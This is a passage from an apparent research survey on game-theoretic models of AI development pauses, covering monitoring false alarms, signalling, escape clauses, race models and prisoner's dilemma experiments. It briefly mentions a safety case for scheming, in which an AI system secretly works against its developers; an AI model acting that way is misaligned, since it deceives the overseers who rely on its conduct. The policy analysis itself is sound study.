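| 4 in 5 | 7 in 10 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 15 quarters | 2.75 |
| 4 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | None is long enough | 1.00 |

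A reviewer who clears most false alarms and never clears a cheat brings the laboratories close to the payoff of 3 they would earn with perfect monitoring. A reviewer who is as likely to believe a cheat as an honest laboratory destroys the agreement. In any one quarter, an honest laboratory benefits equally from either reviewer, so it may not notice the difference until its rival starts cheating.

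The middle rows show that even if the reviewer believes half of the cheats' explanations, the laboratories do better than with no review, provided that they lengthen the suspension from four quarters to six. If they add the reviewer but leave the suspension at four, a laboratory gains by cheating. An agreement that makes departures easier to excuse therefore needs a harsher penalty for those that remain unexcused.

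Bayes' rule shows what the reviewer has to contribute. In the earlier population of 1,000 partners, of whom 5 per cent cheat, an alarm meant a 24 per cent chance of cheating. After a review that never clears a cheat, 30 cheats and 19 honest partners still have an alarm against them, so the chance is 61 per cent. After the credulous review, 6 cheats and 19 honest partners remain, and the chance is 24 per cent again. That review has made punishment rarer without making it any better aimed. (Laboratories with a discount factor above about 0.93 could survive even this, by ending the agreement permanently after an upheld alarm.)

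All of these figures are based on a fixed level of reviewer skill. Cheats will learn which explanations succeed, so an agreement could start in the second row of the table and move towards the last.

### Words about the future and words about the past

When an explanation is cheap talk, meaning that giving it requires no sacrifice and nobody can check it, a reviewer cannot use it to tell an honest laboratory from a cheat. Both want the reviewer to clear them, so both will give whichever explanation is most likely to persuade the reviewer.

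*COMMUNICATION AND MARKET SHARING*, an experimental study of cartels, distinguishes "hard" from "soft" information. Information about a firm's recent conduct is hard because others can in principle verify it. Statements about its plans are soft because they are not binding and other firms cannot verify them by the time they have to act. Soft information can still help firms that are unsure which of several stable outcomes the others expect, as in the assurance game. But even in that game, a company that intends to race does better if its rival slows, so it would announce a slowdown just as a company that intends to slow would.

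An explanation of a departure concerns the past, which gives it an advantage over a promise. Somebody can compare it with the records.

### Evidence, and what silence means

If companies can prove that they are complying with an agreement, rivals can also learn from a refusal to do so. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) traces this argument to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who studied firms that can prove the quality of their products. The firm with the best product has a reason to prove it. Buyers then expect less of the remaining products on average, which gives the best of the remaining firms a reason to prove its quality too. This continues until only the worst firm is silent, so buyers assume that any firm that offers no proof has the worst product.

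The argument is weaker when honest firms cannot always prove their case. In the example, 95 of the 125 partners that set off an alarm are honest. Suppose four in five of these, or 76, kept logs that prove what their chips were doing. Once they produce the logs, 19 honest partners and 30 cheats remain, so a partner that produces none has a 61 per cent chance of being a cheat. If only one in five had kept logs, that chance would be 28 per cent, little more than the 24 per cent from the alarm alone. The value of an explanation therefore depends largely on records that the firm kept before anyone suspected it.

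Honest companies have other reasons for silence, such as trade secrets that their training logs may contain. If an agreement accepts secrecy as an excuse, cheats will use it too. Showing the logs to an independent assessor instead of a rival removes much of the excuse, but the rival has to trust the assessor.

A subtler problem is that a company can choose which evidence to show. Suppose it publishes one test that gives an alarming result for 10 per cent of safe models and 60 per cent of dangerous ones. If everyone knows that it ran only this test, an alarming result is six times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. If everyone knows instead that it ran ten independent tests of this type and published the most alarming result, the published result is only about one and a half times as likely from a dangerous model, because a safe model would give at least one alarming result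 65 per cent of the time. If rivals initially thought the model had a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, the single test raises this to 24 per cent, but the chosen test raises it only to 7.5 per cent. Logs from a company under suspicion are likewise weaker evidence if it publishes only the most favourable ones.

### Warnings that rivals suspect

A company may want to exaggerate a danger to make its rivals slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines this possibility. It describes two competing AI laboratories, each with a private system that warns it of risks from its models. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

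The model produces a "hysteresis trap", in which both laboratories require too high a level of risk before they act, because they fear losing their position in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. The model also shows that a laboratory can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe. Rivals find a warning most credible when they are close to being able to verify it themselves.

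This last result is a problem for pacing agreements because the laboratory with the most advanced model is likely to see a new danger first, when its rivals have no comparable model on which to repeat the test. Its warning is therefore least credible when it would be most useful. Letting rivals or a shared assessor run the test on the advanced model would help. Agreeing on the tests beforehand would also help, because the laboratory could no longer pick the most alarming ones. The paper also assesses how well current early warning systems resist strategic manipulation, and proposes a simplified method for scoring warnings. The method builds on a published safety case for scheming, a structured argument about the risk that an AI system secretly works against its developers.

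Belief alone may not change behaviour. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a limited disaster makes the players think AI is more dangerous, but it does not decisively affect the race because the winner still takes nearly everything. A player that thinks it is more likely to win than its rival may even speed up. The disaster slows the race only if it leads to something that changes the payoffs, such as liability for the harm.

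### Costs that a cheat would not pay

When evidence is missing, a company can sometimes show its good faith by doing something that would not be worthwhile for a company that meant to cheat. The economist Michael Spence set out the condition for this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. Each unit of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive worker 1. Employers pay a wage of 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. If the required amount is between 1 and 2 units, only productive workers find it worthwhile, so their education identifies them even though it teaches them nothing.

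Being cleared is worth about 5.2 units to a laboratory facing a four-quarter suspension. Suppose it offers to stop work on all its large computing clusters for a week while an assessor searches them. An honest laboratory loses a week's work, worth perhaps 1 unit. A cheat also exposes and forfeits its hidden training run, a loss of perhaps 8 units. Only the honest laboratory would make the offer. A donation of 6 units to safety research would be a much larger sacrifice for the honest laboratory but a worse signal, because it costs the cheat the same.

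A signal should therefore be easier for an innocent laboratory to send than for a guilty one, and this difference matters more than the signal's size. Being cleared may also be worth more to a cheat than to an honest laboratory, because the cheat can then carry on cheating. A signal whose burden on a cheat is only slightly above 5.2 might therefore not stop it from imitating an honest laboratory.

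### Apologies and compensation

A search can show whether a hidden run exists but reveals little about why someone started it. If a research group exceeded the limit, its company can apologise but may have no way to prove that management knew nothing.

Benjamin Ho's *Apologies as Signals* (2012) treats an apology as a costly signal in a relationship where one partner cannot tell whether a bad result came from bad luck or bad intentions. If apologising required no sacrifice, everyone would do it and apologies would carry no information. An apology restores trust when only partners who value the relationship are willing to make the sacrifice it requires.

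Luis Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found a related condition in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (2015). They studied how strategies spread through a population that plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma under agreements. The successful players took revenge when an agreement failed. Once players could apologise by giving up some of their payoff, and others could forgive them, agreements survived even frequent mistakes and cooperation rose, but only if the amount given up exceeded a certain threshold. Below it, a player could break the agreement, apologise at little loss and do the same again.

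For the two laboratories, this threshold is about 4.4, the smallest fine that deters cheating in the earlier example with separate alarms. Suppose a laboratory whose alarm rings can either compensate the other in the next quarter or accept a four-quarter suspension, which would cost it 6.9. Compensation between 4.4 and 6.9 then deters cheating, and the laboratory would rather pay it than be suspended. If refusing led to a suspension of only two quarters, a laboratory would pay at most 3.8, which is too little to deter cheating.

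Nobody has to decide whether the departure was innocent. The contrite player described in the previous section applies the same principle without money, because it loses more from the retaliation it accepts than it gained from its slip.

### Paying for an exception in advance

A company may also know in advance that it will have to depart from the agreement. For example, it might need a training run above the agreed limit to repair a dangerous flaw in a model that many hospitals use. An escape clause would let it announce the departure, accept a penalty and later return to the agreement.

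Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner analysed escape clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, governments agree to keep tariffs low but cannot foresee how much pressure they will face from voters and industries at home. Without an escape clause, a government under severe pressure breaks the agreement. If using the clause carries no penalty, governments use it constantly. The penalty must deter governments under ordinary pressure from using the clause, but be light enough that a government under severe pressure accepts it instead of breaking the agreement. Other governments do not need to see how much pressure that government is under, because its willingness to accept the penalty is evidence of the pressure.

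The two laboratories must set such a price within a much narrower range, because a laboratory that departs from the agreement can also hide its departure. Suppose that compensation after an alarm is 5 and that nobody acts on alarms in a quarter for which a laboratory has declared an exception.

| The laboratory's choice | Immediate gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 0.10 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.45 |
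| Depart secretly | 2, or more in an emergency | 0.60 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.70 |
| Declare an exception | 2, or more in an emergency | The price of the exception |

In an ordinary quarter, a laboratory declares an exception unless the price of doing so is at least 2.45. In an emergency, it declares one instead of departing secretly only if the price is at most 2.70. The workable range is therefore very narrow, and all of it is below the 3 that the other laboratory loses, so a price that fully compensated that loss would lead laboratories to depart secretly again. With a detection rate of 0.90, the upper limit rises to 4.05 and full compensation becomes possible. A higher penalty for undeclared departures has a similar effect. An escape clause therefore cannot replace monitoring, because laboratories use it honestly only when they expect that hiding a departure will probably fail.

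The same upper limit applies to a company that discovers its own accidental breach before the monitor does. If it would lose more than 2.70 by confessing, it does better to stay silent and risk being caught. To get companies to report their own accidents, an agreement has to penalize those that confess clearly less than those that are caught. But it cannot forgive every confession, or companies would break the agreement's limit deliberately and then confess.

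Money is a poor measure of the penalty when companies differ greatly in wealth. It may be better to take the penalty in the same form as the gain from the breach. For example, a laboratory that used an extra month of computing could give up more than a month of its allowance in the following quarter, and have an assessor confirm it.

### What an explanation would have to contain

Suppose a monitor detects a training run above an agreed limit, and the company replies that a research group started it without telling management. The results above suggest what a rival should look for in the reply.

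1. **The facts, in the agreement's own terms.** The company gives the dates of the run, the amount of computing and what the resulting model can do, so that others can check the account and estimate how much the company gained.
2. **One definite cause.** "The management did not know" implies that certain records exist, such as the request for chips and the message in which an executive first heard of the run. If the company claims instead that the limit was ambiguous, it should have written down its reading before the run started. A vague reply that covers both possibilities is hard for anyone to refute.
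3. **Complete records, of a kind agreed beforehand.** An assessor whom the company does not control confirms that it has handed over all the logs for the period, including the unhelpful ones.
4. **The date on which the company found out.** A report that arrives before the alarm is better evidence of good faith than one that arrives after it, if the company did not know that an alarm was coming.
5. **An offer that would hurt a cheat.** The company might let an assessor search its other clusters for similar runs.
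6. **Repayment of the gain.** It could delete the model, although its researchers will still remember what they learned from it. The company may therefore owe some of its future computing as well.
7. **Its earlier explanations.** Each one may sound reasonable alone. But with the error rates of the example, an honest laboratory has a 4 per cent chance of three or more alarms in two years, compared with 95 per cent for one that cheats throughout.

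Some items matter more for some departures than for others. Rivals don't need to be right about the company's motives if it repays more than it gained, allowing for the chance that nobody would have noticed, but they depend entirely on the evidence if it repays nothing.

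## Theory: models of an AI race in which stopping is hard to observe

In the earlier sections, two laboratories already have an agreement and watch each other for breaches. But when a pacing agreement begins, each company must decide whether to stop while it is still unsure that its rivals will. Researchers have built several models of this problem for AI, most of them in 2026. In these models, a race can end in a disaster that also ruins the winner.

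### How far a race goes when stops are visible

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance their own technology at the same constant speed until they stop permanently. Each firm earns more the further its own technology has advanced and less the further its rival's has. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end the profits of both. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, depends on the more advanced firm's level. If both firms stop before a disaster, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

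For a firm whose rival has stopped, another month of development raises all future profits by some percentage but also exposes them to some chance of disaster. The firm stops once the chance of disaster is as large as the percentage gain. Fudenberg and Koh calculate when this would happen if the rival's technology stayed at the firm's current level. A firm that expects this of a rival that is still racing is too optimistic, so no firm has a better reason to continue than one with that belief.

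They prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past this "frozen-rival" limit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice, find itself alone in the race and stop too. The firm prefers ending the race this way to continuing. The technology also advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

In one of the paper's examples, the firms share a prize that grows with their technology. If time is measured in years, both stop after one year when they always split the prize evenly. If the more advanced firm gets a moderately larger share, the limit rises to about three and a half years. Competition makes the race longer and more dangerous, but both firms still eventually stop.

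This result can depend on the danger disappearing when development stops. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the technology remains as dangerous as it was when the last firm stopped, so stopping only prevents the hazard from rising further. With the same figures, the limit is still about one year if the firms split the prize evenly, but their theorem no longer gives any upper limit if the more advanced firm gets the larger share. AI probably lies between the two assumptions about danger, since thieves can steal a finished model and users can misuse it long after training has ended.

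### Waiting for the other to stop

In the main version of the model, news that a firm has stopped arrives after a random delay. The news is never wrong, but until it arrives, a rival cannot tell whether the firm has stopped or is still racing. A firm that stops first therefore loses ground during the delay, while the danger continues.

The table uses the values from the paper's figures, again with time in years. The hazard is 1.0 per year, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year. The discount rate is 0.1, a year of development raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 0.5, and a year of a rival's development lowers them at a rate of 0.25. The payoffs are in years of current profit. Racing for ever is worth 1.18 and an immediate joint stop is worth 10. (These values break one of the model's stated conditions, that the discount rate exceed 0.25, but the payoffs are still finite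 because the hazard also discounts the future.)

| Average detection lag | Stopping first, if the rival stops on hearing of it | Racing until news arrives, if the rival has already stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 |

With a lag of 20 years, stopping first is worse than racing for ever, so two firms that expect each other to race will both race until disaster strikes. Stopping first becomes better when the lag falls below a critical value of 15 years. Almost any monitoring would be fast enough to meet this limit, but the limit is so long only because racing is close to suicidal. If the hazard were 0.6 and the discount rate 0.3, the critical lag would be 28 months.

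Even when the lag is short enough, each firm would rather be the second to stop. This creates a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides suffer until one gives in. With a lag of one month, stopping second is worth 0.54 more than stopping first. But if both delay for a month, each firm is about 0.6 worse off, so neither gains by holding out for much longer than the lag.

Fudenberg and Koh show that, if detection is fast enough and some technical conditions hold, the expected overshoot past the frozen-rival limit shrinks in proportion to the detection lag. With the figures above, their formula guarantees an overshoot of at most 16 days for a lag of one day, and at most about five months for a lag of one week. It guarantees nothing if the average lag is longer than 19 days. The true overshoot may be much smaller, since the formula has to cover every equilibrium.

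### When a rival may never stop

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may instead be a type that never stops. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational. The firms can now end the race by stopping together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. The outcome depends on which of three zones their trust falls into.

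- **Low trust.** Every equilibrium is a race to ruin. Stopping is too likely to go unanswered.
- **Intermediate trust.** Rational firms can stop together, but racing for ever is also an equilibrium, and neither firm is willing to go first.
- **High trust.** Racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by stopping first if its rival is too likely to hold out. Two rational firms may still fail to stop, but the probability shrinks quickly as trust grows. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice the threshold, it is at most 25 per cent.

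Faster detection makes it harder for two firms to stop simultaneously but easier for them to stop one after the other. Suppose both firms have promised to stop at midnight. Either can secretly carry on until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. Waiting years for confirmation carries a serious risk of disaster, but waiting months is much less risky, so each firm waits and neither stops. Still faster detection solves this problem by letting one firm stop first and expect a rational rival to follow quickly.

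In the paper's example, a firm gives its rival about an 8 per cent chance of being rational. A joint stop is possible if the average lag is more than 2.3 years. If the lag is between 7 months and 2.3 years, the firms always race to ruin. Below 7 months, it becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first. The extreme hazard also explains the surprising result that 8 per cent trust can be enough. The milder case in the table below changes only the hazard and the discount rate.

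| | Paper's figures | Milder case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard per year | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Discount rate per year | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Trust below which no speed of detection prevents a race to ruin | 5% | 27% |
| Range of trust in which faster detection can first hurt and then help | 7–12% | 57–70% |

The harmful effect occurs only within a limited range of trust, but in the milder case this range includes ordinary levels of confidence in a rival. A moderate improvement in monitoring could therefore undo a plan that relies on a common stopping date. An assessor could prevent this by confirming that a company has stopped before telling it about its rival's stop, so that the company would have no reason to wait for news.

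### Slowing to the speed of safety research

Real companies can slow down without stopping, and can speed up again later. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm can likewise choose any speed between zero and a maximum, and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. "Pacing" here means keeping level with safety research.

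Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed, development affects profits as in the earlier example, and the hazard is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety. If the hazard is below 0.125 per year, firms that start level with safety cannot sustain joint pacing, and both earn more by racing. Between 0.125 and 0.25, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. If safety advanced at 90 per cent of the maximum speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.025 and 0.05, because firms would give up much less growth to keep level with it.

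In the middle range, each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure from it. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is developing. The paper therefore considers a case in which a new AI model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead that its rival's response will not remove.

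With a discount rate of 0.5 and a hazard of 0.2, pacing is possible in the example if models stay hidden for no more than about 27 months. The limit drops to about seven months at a hazard of 0.15 and falls to zero as the hazard approaches 0.125. Above 0.25, pacing is possible however long models stay hidden. Transparency about internal models is therefore most useful when the danger is moderate. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* suggests that an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, could shorten the delay by tracking models a company has built but not yet released.

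### A pause that becomes harder to police

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower, though much of the reasoning also applies to companies. Both countries stop improving their models and continue safety research, while their computing power keeps growing. If the follower starts a secret project later in the pause, it therefore has more chips and can close the gap faster. This leaves the leader less time to discover the project and respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

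Gan's illustrative payoffs for each country are 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 for advancing while the other pauses, and 0.6 for pausing while the other advances. Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of *m* per month. If a finding arrives within the *w* months available for a response, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only 1.0. The chance of escaping detection for that long is e^(−*mw*), so cheating does not pay if

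e^(−*mw*) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Each country will also want the agreement only if monitoring, which costs it 27*m*, doesn't cost more than it gains from cooperating. That gain is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating at a cost both countries will accept only if the response time, *w*, is at least 6.9 months.

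| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed for deterrence | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring would still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation ends earlier, at month 10.9. If both countries commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

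The figure of 18.9 months illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind, that computing power doubles every six months, that the planned pause lasts 36 months and that the leader's secret project would need a fixed 12 months to succeed. The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented. Deterrence is also modest, since at the minimum rate of monitoring a developer that cheated would still have a 68 per cent chance of success. It complies only because its losses in the other 32 per cent of cases would be large enough to deter it.

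The model also assumes, less plausibly, that the follower wins its prize as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the whole pause and then restarts still reaches the most advanced stage first. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

The results for evenly matched rivals may be more relevant to AI companies. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If the two are also equal in capability, cooperation can last until month 12.4 when a 12-month lead is decisive, but cannot begin when a six-month lead is decisive. Companies could perhaps avoid this by limiting the growth of their computing power as well as its use, an option that Gan does not model.

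### Promises that a company can decline

A voluntary agreement also leaves companies free to stay out. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) asked whether this freedom is a weakness. In their model, two developers race for a large prize. Working safely is slower and more expensive, but a developer that works unsafely risks losing everything it has gained.

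If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, there are three zones. When the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, the developers do better on average if both take it. Above 78 per cent, safety wins without any help. In between, both would do better if both worked safely, but unsafe developers tend to take over. The study simulates a population in which players copy successful strategies, of which there are five:

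1. Promise safety and keep the promise if the other player also promises, but never punish.
2. Make no promise but always work safely.
3. Promise safety and then cheat.
4. Make no promise and work unsafely.
5. Promise safety, keep the promise if the other player also promises, and punish a partner that cheats.

Players using the first or fifth strategy work unsafely if the other player refuses to promise. Punishment slows the offender, and a player that punishes another also loses some speed. When an outside institution does the punishing, the fifth strategy disappears and no player loses speed by punishing another.

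Han and colleagues compared this arrangement with punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the offender had promised anything. In the low-risk zone, punishing all unsafe work deterred risk-taking that would have left the players better off, when the punishment slowed the offender a lot and the punisher little. Under voluntary commitments, players could openly decline to commit and take the risk. In the middle zone, commitments produced more safe work than punishment alone, especially when punishing slowed both sides equally. Players of the fifth type work safely with each other but don't let a player who openly refuses to commit gain an advantage. Some players still broke their commitments when punishment was inefficient. In the high-risk zone, most players worked safely under either system.

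Voluntary commitments therefore do better when a regulator cannot tell how great the risk is, or when punishment is weak. But the model counts only the developers' own gains and losses, and in it a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. The claim that unsafe work is best in the low-risk zone does not apply to disasters that also harm rivals or the public. The players in the model also detect every broken promise, which AI developers cannot yet do.

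### Is a joint pause easy or irrational?

The AI researcher Katja Grace has argued that the leading companies face an easy assurance game. Some of their leaders' statements fit this. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" in January 2026 when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The opposite view is that pausing is always dominated, meaning a company does better by advancing whatever its rivals do. Gan assumes this is true of countries when there is no monitoring.

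The profit formula in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* shows how each view could be right at a different level of danger. Suppose two firms start level with safety and each must choose once and for all between pacing and racing. The table gives one firm's payoff in years of current profit, using the same figures as before.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | It races, rival paces | Both race | It paces, rival races | Resulting game |
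|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 4.44 | 2.86 | 1.67 | Both prefer a race |
| 0.2 | 2.67 | 3.08 | 2.22 | 1.43 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3 | 2.67 | 2.35 | 1.82 | 1.25 | Assurance game |

The hazards in these rows correspond to a yearly chance of disaster of roughly 10, 18 and 26 per cent. Experts who agree that racing is dangerous could easily disagree by this much. Two companies could too, in which case one might be waiting for reassurance while the other intends to cheat.

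Gan's example is similarly sensitive to the chance of catastrophe if one country advances alone, which it sets at 20 per cent. If this chance were above 34 per cent, advancing alone would be worth less than a joint pause, and the game would become an assurance game. But greater danger can also make cheating harder to deter. In Gan's baseline simulation, the risks are higher than in the example, and a full race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. The leader would at first rather let a cheat advance alone than restart its own development. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating until safety research has made a race less deadly.

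Pausing is therefore not always dominated. Even when it is dominated in a one-off choice, as in the table's middle row, firms can sustain pacing if they see each other's progress soon enough to respond. Firms may also fail to stop in an assurance game, where each prefers to stop if the other does. *Racing to Ruin* begins with such a game, and its two rational firms can still race until disaster because news is slow or trust is low.

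In all these models, firms maximise profit or a similar payoff. Executives who also care about their own deaths or other people's would give more weight to a disaster, which would make their situation more like the assurance game. Executives who doubt that a disaster is likely would believe they are in the situation described in the first row of the table.

### More companies and less certain evidence

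No model includes all the choices AI developers have. *Racing to Ruin* leaves out partial slowdowns and pauses that a company can reverse. This probably makes stopping first look riskier than it is, since a real company could pause for a month, see whether anyone follows and resume if nobody does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes both options, but assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. In reality, a company that moved staff and chips from training to safety would shorten its wait. Gan's model allows a restart but no intermediate speed, and the parties cannot renegotiate during the pause.

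The models also leave out false alarms, so evidence in them may be late or missing but is never wrong. Companies that design their monitoring only for speed could end up with the unreliable alarms that make the two-laboratory agreement fail.

The main results also concern two parties. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit holds for more firms if everyone sees every stop, because each firm that stops leads the next to stop. However, trust is harder to establish among more firms, because the danger remains if even one keeps racing. If a company is 90 per cent confident that each of five rivals will stop, and their decisions are independent, it should put the chance that all five stop at only 59 per cent. That is below the two-thirds confidence needed in the first section's assurance game.

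## Experiments: cooperation when actions are misread

The models in the last three sections show what cooperation rational parties could sustain. To see what people do, experimenters have volunteers play similar games for money. In most of the experiments below, a computer introduces errors at a rate that the players know. "Cooperating" in these games stands for complying with an agreement, and "defecting" stands for departing from it, by accident or on purpose.

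### When a partner's move may be an accident

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player could cooperate or defect. Cooperating cost the player 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the treatment, while defecting had no effect on either player's points. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but saw only the final version of their partner's. A game lasted about eight rounds, and then each player got a new anonymous partner. People played about ten games and earned $22 on average, including a fixed $10.

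Players in this experiment know when their partner has defected, because a defection deprives them of points, but they cannot be sure it was intended. The closest parallel is a company that has visibly exceeded a limit and says it was an accident. A monitor's false alarm about a compliant company is a different problem.

People cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time when the payoffs allowed a cooperative equilibrium, and 32 per cent of the time when they did not. The theory correctly predicts less cooperation in the second case, but it predicts none at all. With the most generous payoffs, people cooperated 78 per cent of the time without errors and 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, but only 59 per cent when it reversed one in eight.

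The errors made people much slower to punish. After a partner's first defection, they still cooperated in the next round 63 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues call this leniency. The errors had a much smaller effect on what they call forgiveness, which is going back to cooperation after it has broken down. People did this in 18 to 33 per cent of rounds, compared with 6 to 28 per cent without errors.

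Bayes' rule helps explain why such patience is sensible. Suppose that one partner in five always tries to defect and the rest always try to cooperate. If one move in eight is reversed, a defection is seven times as likely from the first kind of partner as from the second, and a cooperative move is one-seventh as likely, so seeing one of each leaves the odds unchanged.

| Partner's moves so far | Chance that the partner always tries to defect |
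|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Cooperated | 3% |
| Cooperated, then defected | 20% |
| Cooperated, then defected twice | 64% |

The strategies people used fit this pattern. Fudenberg and colleagues used the players' moves to estimate how many followed each of 20 strategies. Relatively few used tit-for-tat or Pavlov. Players using the most common cooperative strategies either waited for two defections in a row and then punished for one or two rounds, or waited for two or three bad rounds and then never cooperated again. The second approach resembles the cartel rules of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, which prescribe harsh punishment but only after very bad evidence. No strategy accounted for more than 30 per cent of players in any treatment.

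In the treatments with a cooperative equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful strategies were lenient. A substantial number of players still always defected in these treatments, and they did poorly. In the treatment without such an equilibrium, always defecting was the most common strategy and earned the most.

People overlooked more first defections than Molander's remedy of forgiving a fixed share of defections at random would allow. With these payoffs and errors, the largest share that still deters defection is 62 per cent in the most generous treatment and 24 per cent when cooperation gives the partner 4 points. People could exceed these limits without encouraging defection because they were less patient with a second defection.

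A careful cheat can still exploit such leniency. Against a partner that punishes only two defections in a row, a player in a long game with the most generous payoffs earns about 5.2 points a round by always cooperating, 2.2 by always defecting, and 5.3 by defecting every other round. Some players told the experimenters that they had tried something similar, cooperating at first and then defecting in the hope that their partner would blame the errors.

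Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the main results of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in 2016, according to FORRT's atlas of replications. But the exact percentages depend on who is playing. A later experiment in Nottingham, described below, found substantially less cooperation under the same rules.

Unlike AI developers, these players knew the exact error rate, took an average of 1.3 seconds per decision, and could learn from one partner how to treat the next. A developer has to guess how often its rivals have accidents, and will face the same few rivals throughout. Even so, a company that cares only about profit would have the same main reason to be lenient as the players did. Fudenberg and colleagues also measured the players' generosity towards strangers, and concluded that their leniency came mainly from strategic calculation.

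Patience may also depend on knowing who defected. Fudenberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in which players saw only a noisy number instead of their partner's move. The number was equally likely to be bad whichever of the two had defected, much like the market price in Green and Porter's cartel. Except when there was no noise, these players used trigger strategies that depended only on the previous round. AI companies would be in a similar position if they could see only a measure of the whole industry's progress.

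### When players can say what they intended

*I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) reports a version of the game in which players could explain an accidental move, which the Harvard players could not do. The experiment had 312 participants at the University of Nottingham, with the same chance of error and expected length of game as at Harvard. In half of the sessions, each player sent one of two messages with every move, meaning either "I chose to cooperate" or "I chose to defect". The computer could reverse the move but not the message, and nobody could check whether the message was true.

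The researchers also varied the return on cooperation. The partner gained either twice or one and a half times what the cooperating player paid.

| | Higher return | Lower return |
|---|---|---|
| Players who tried to cooperate in the first round, without messages | 47% | 39% |
| The same, with messages | 60% | 28% |
| Attempts to cooperate over all rounds, without messages | 33% | 25% |
| The same, with messages | 44% | 21% |
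| Messages that matched the intended move | 78% | 68% |
| Defections with a claim of good intentions that really were accidents | 24% | 8% |
| Partners who cooperated after such a claim | 33% | 14% |

Messages raised cooperation when the return was higher. When the return was lower, messages seem to have reduced cooperation, although the fall in the first round was only marginally significant (p = 0.063) and the overall fall could easily be due to chance. Arechar and colleagues tentatively suggest that messages help people settle on cooperation when it is already in their interest, but that otherwise a claim of good intentions is not credible and may even arouse suspicion.

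The messages were cheap talk and added no new public equilibria to the game, so standard theory gives little reason to expect them to have any effect. People were more honest than the theory would suggest. More than half lied in at most 30 per cent of rounds, although over 90 per cent lied at least once.

Almost every lie came from a player who defected on purpose and claimed good intentions. Players admitted deliberate defections about 60 per cent of the time, but less than half the time when it was their first defection in a game. Later defections may often have been punishments, which a player has good reason to announce. If the same is true of companies, a rival's statement that it is retaliating deserves more trust than a claim that its first breach was an accident.

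Most excuses were false, but an excuse still roughly doubled the chance that a defection was accidental. With the higher return, about 10 per cent of all defections can have been accidents, given how often players tried to cooperate, compared with 24 per cent of defections that came with an excuse. With the lower return, the shares were about 4 and 8 per cent.

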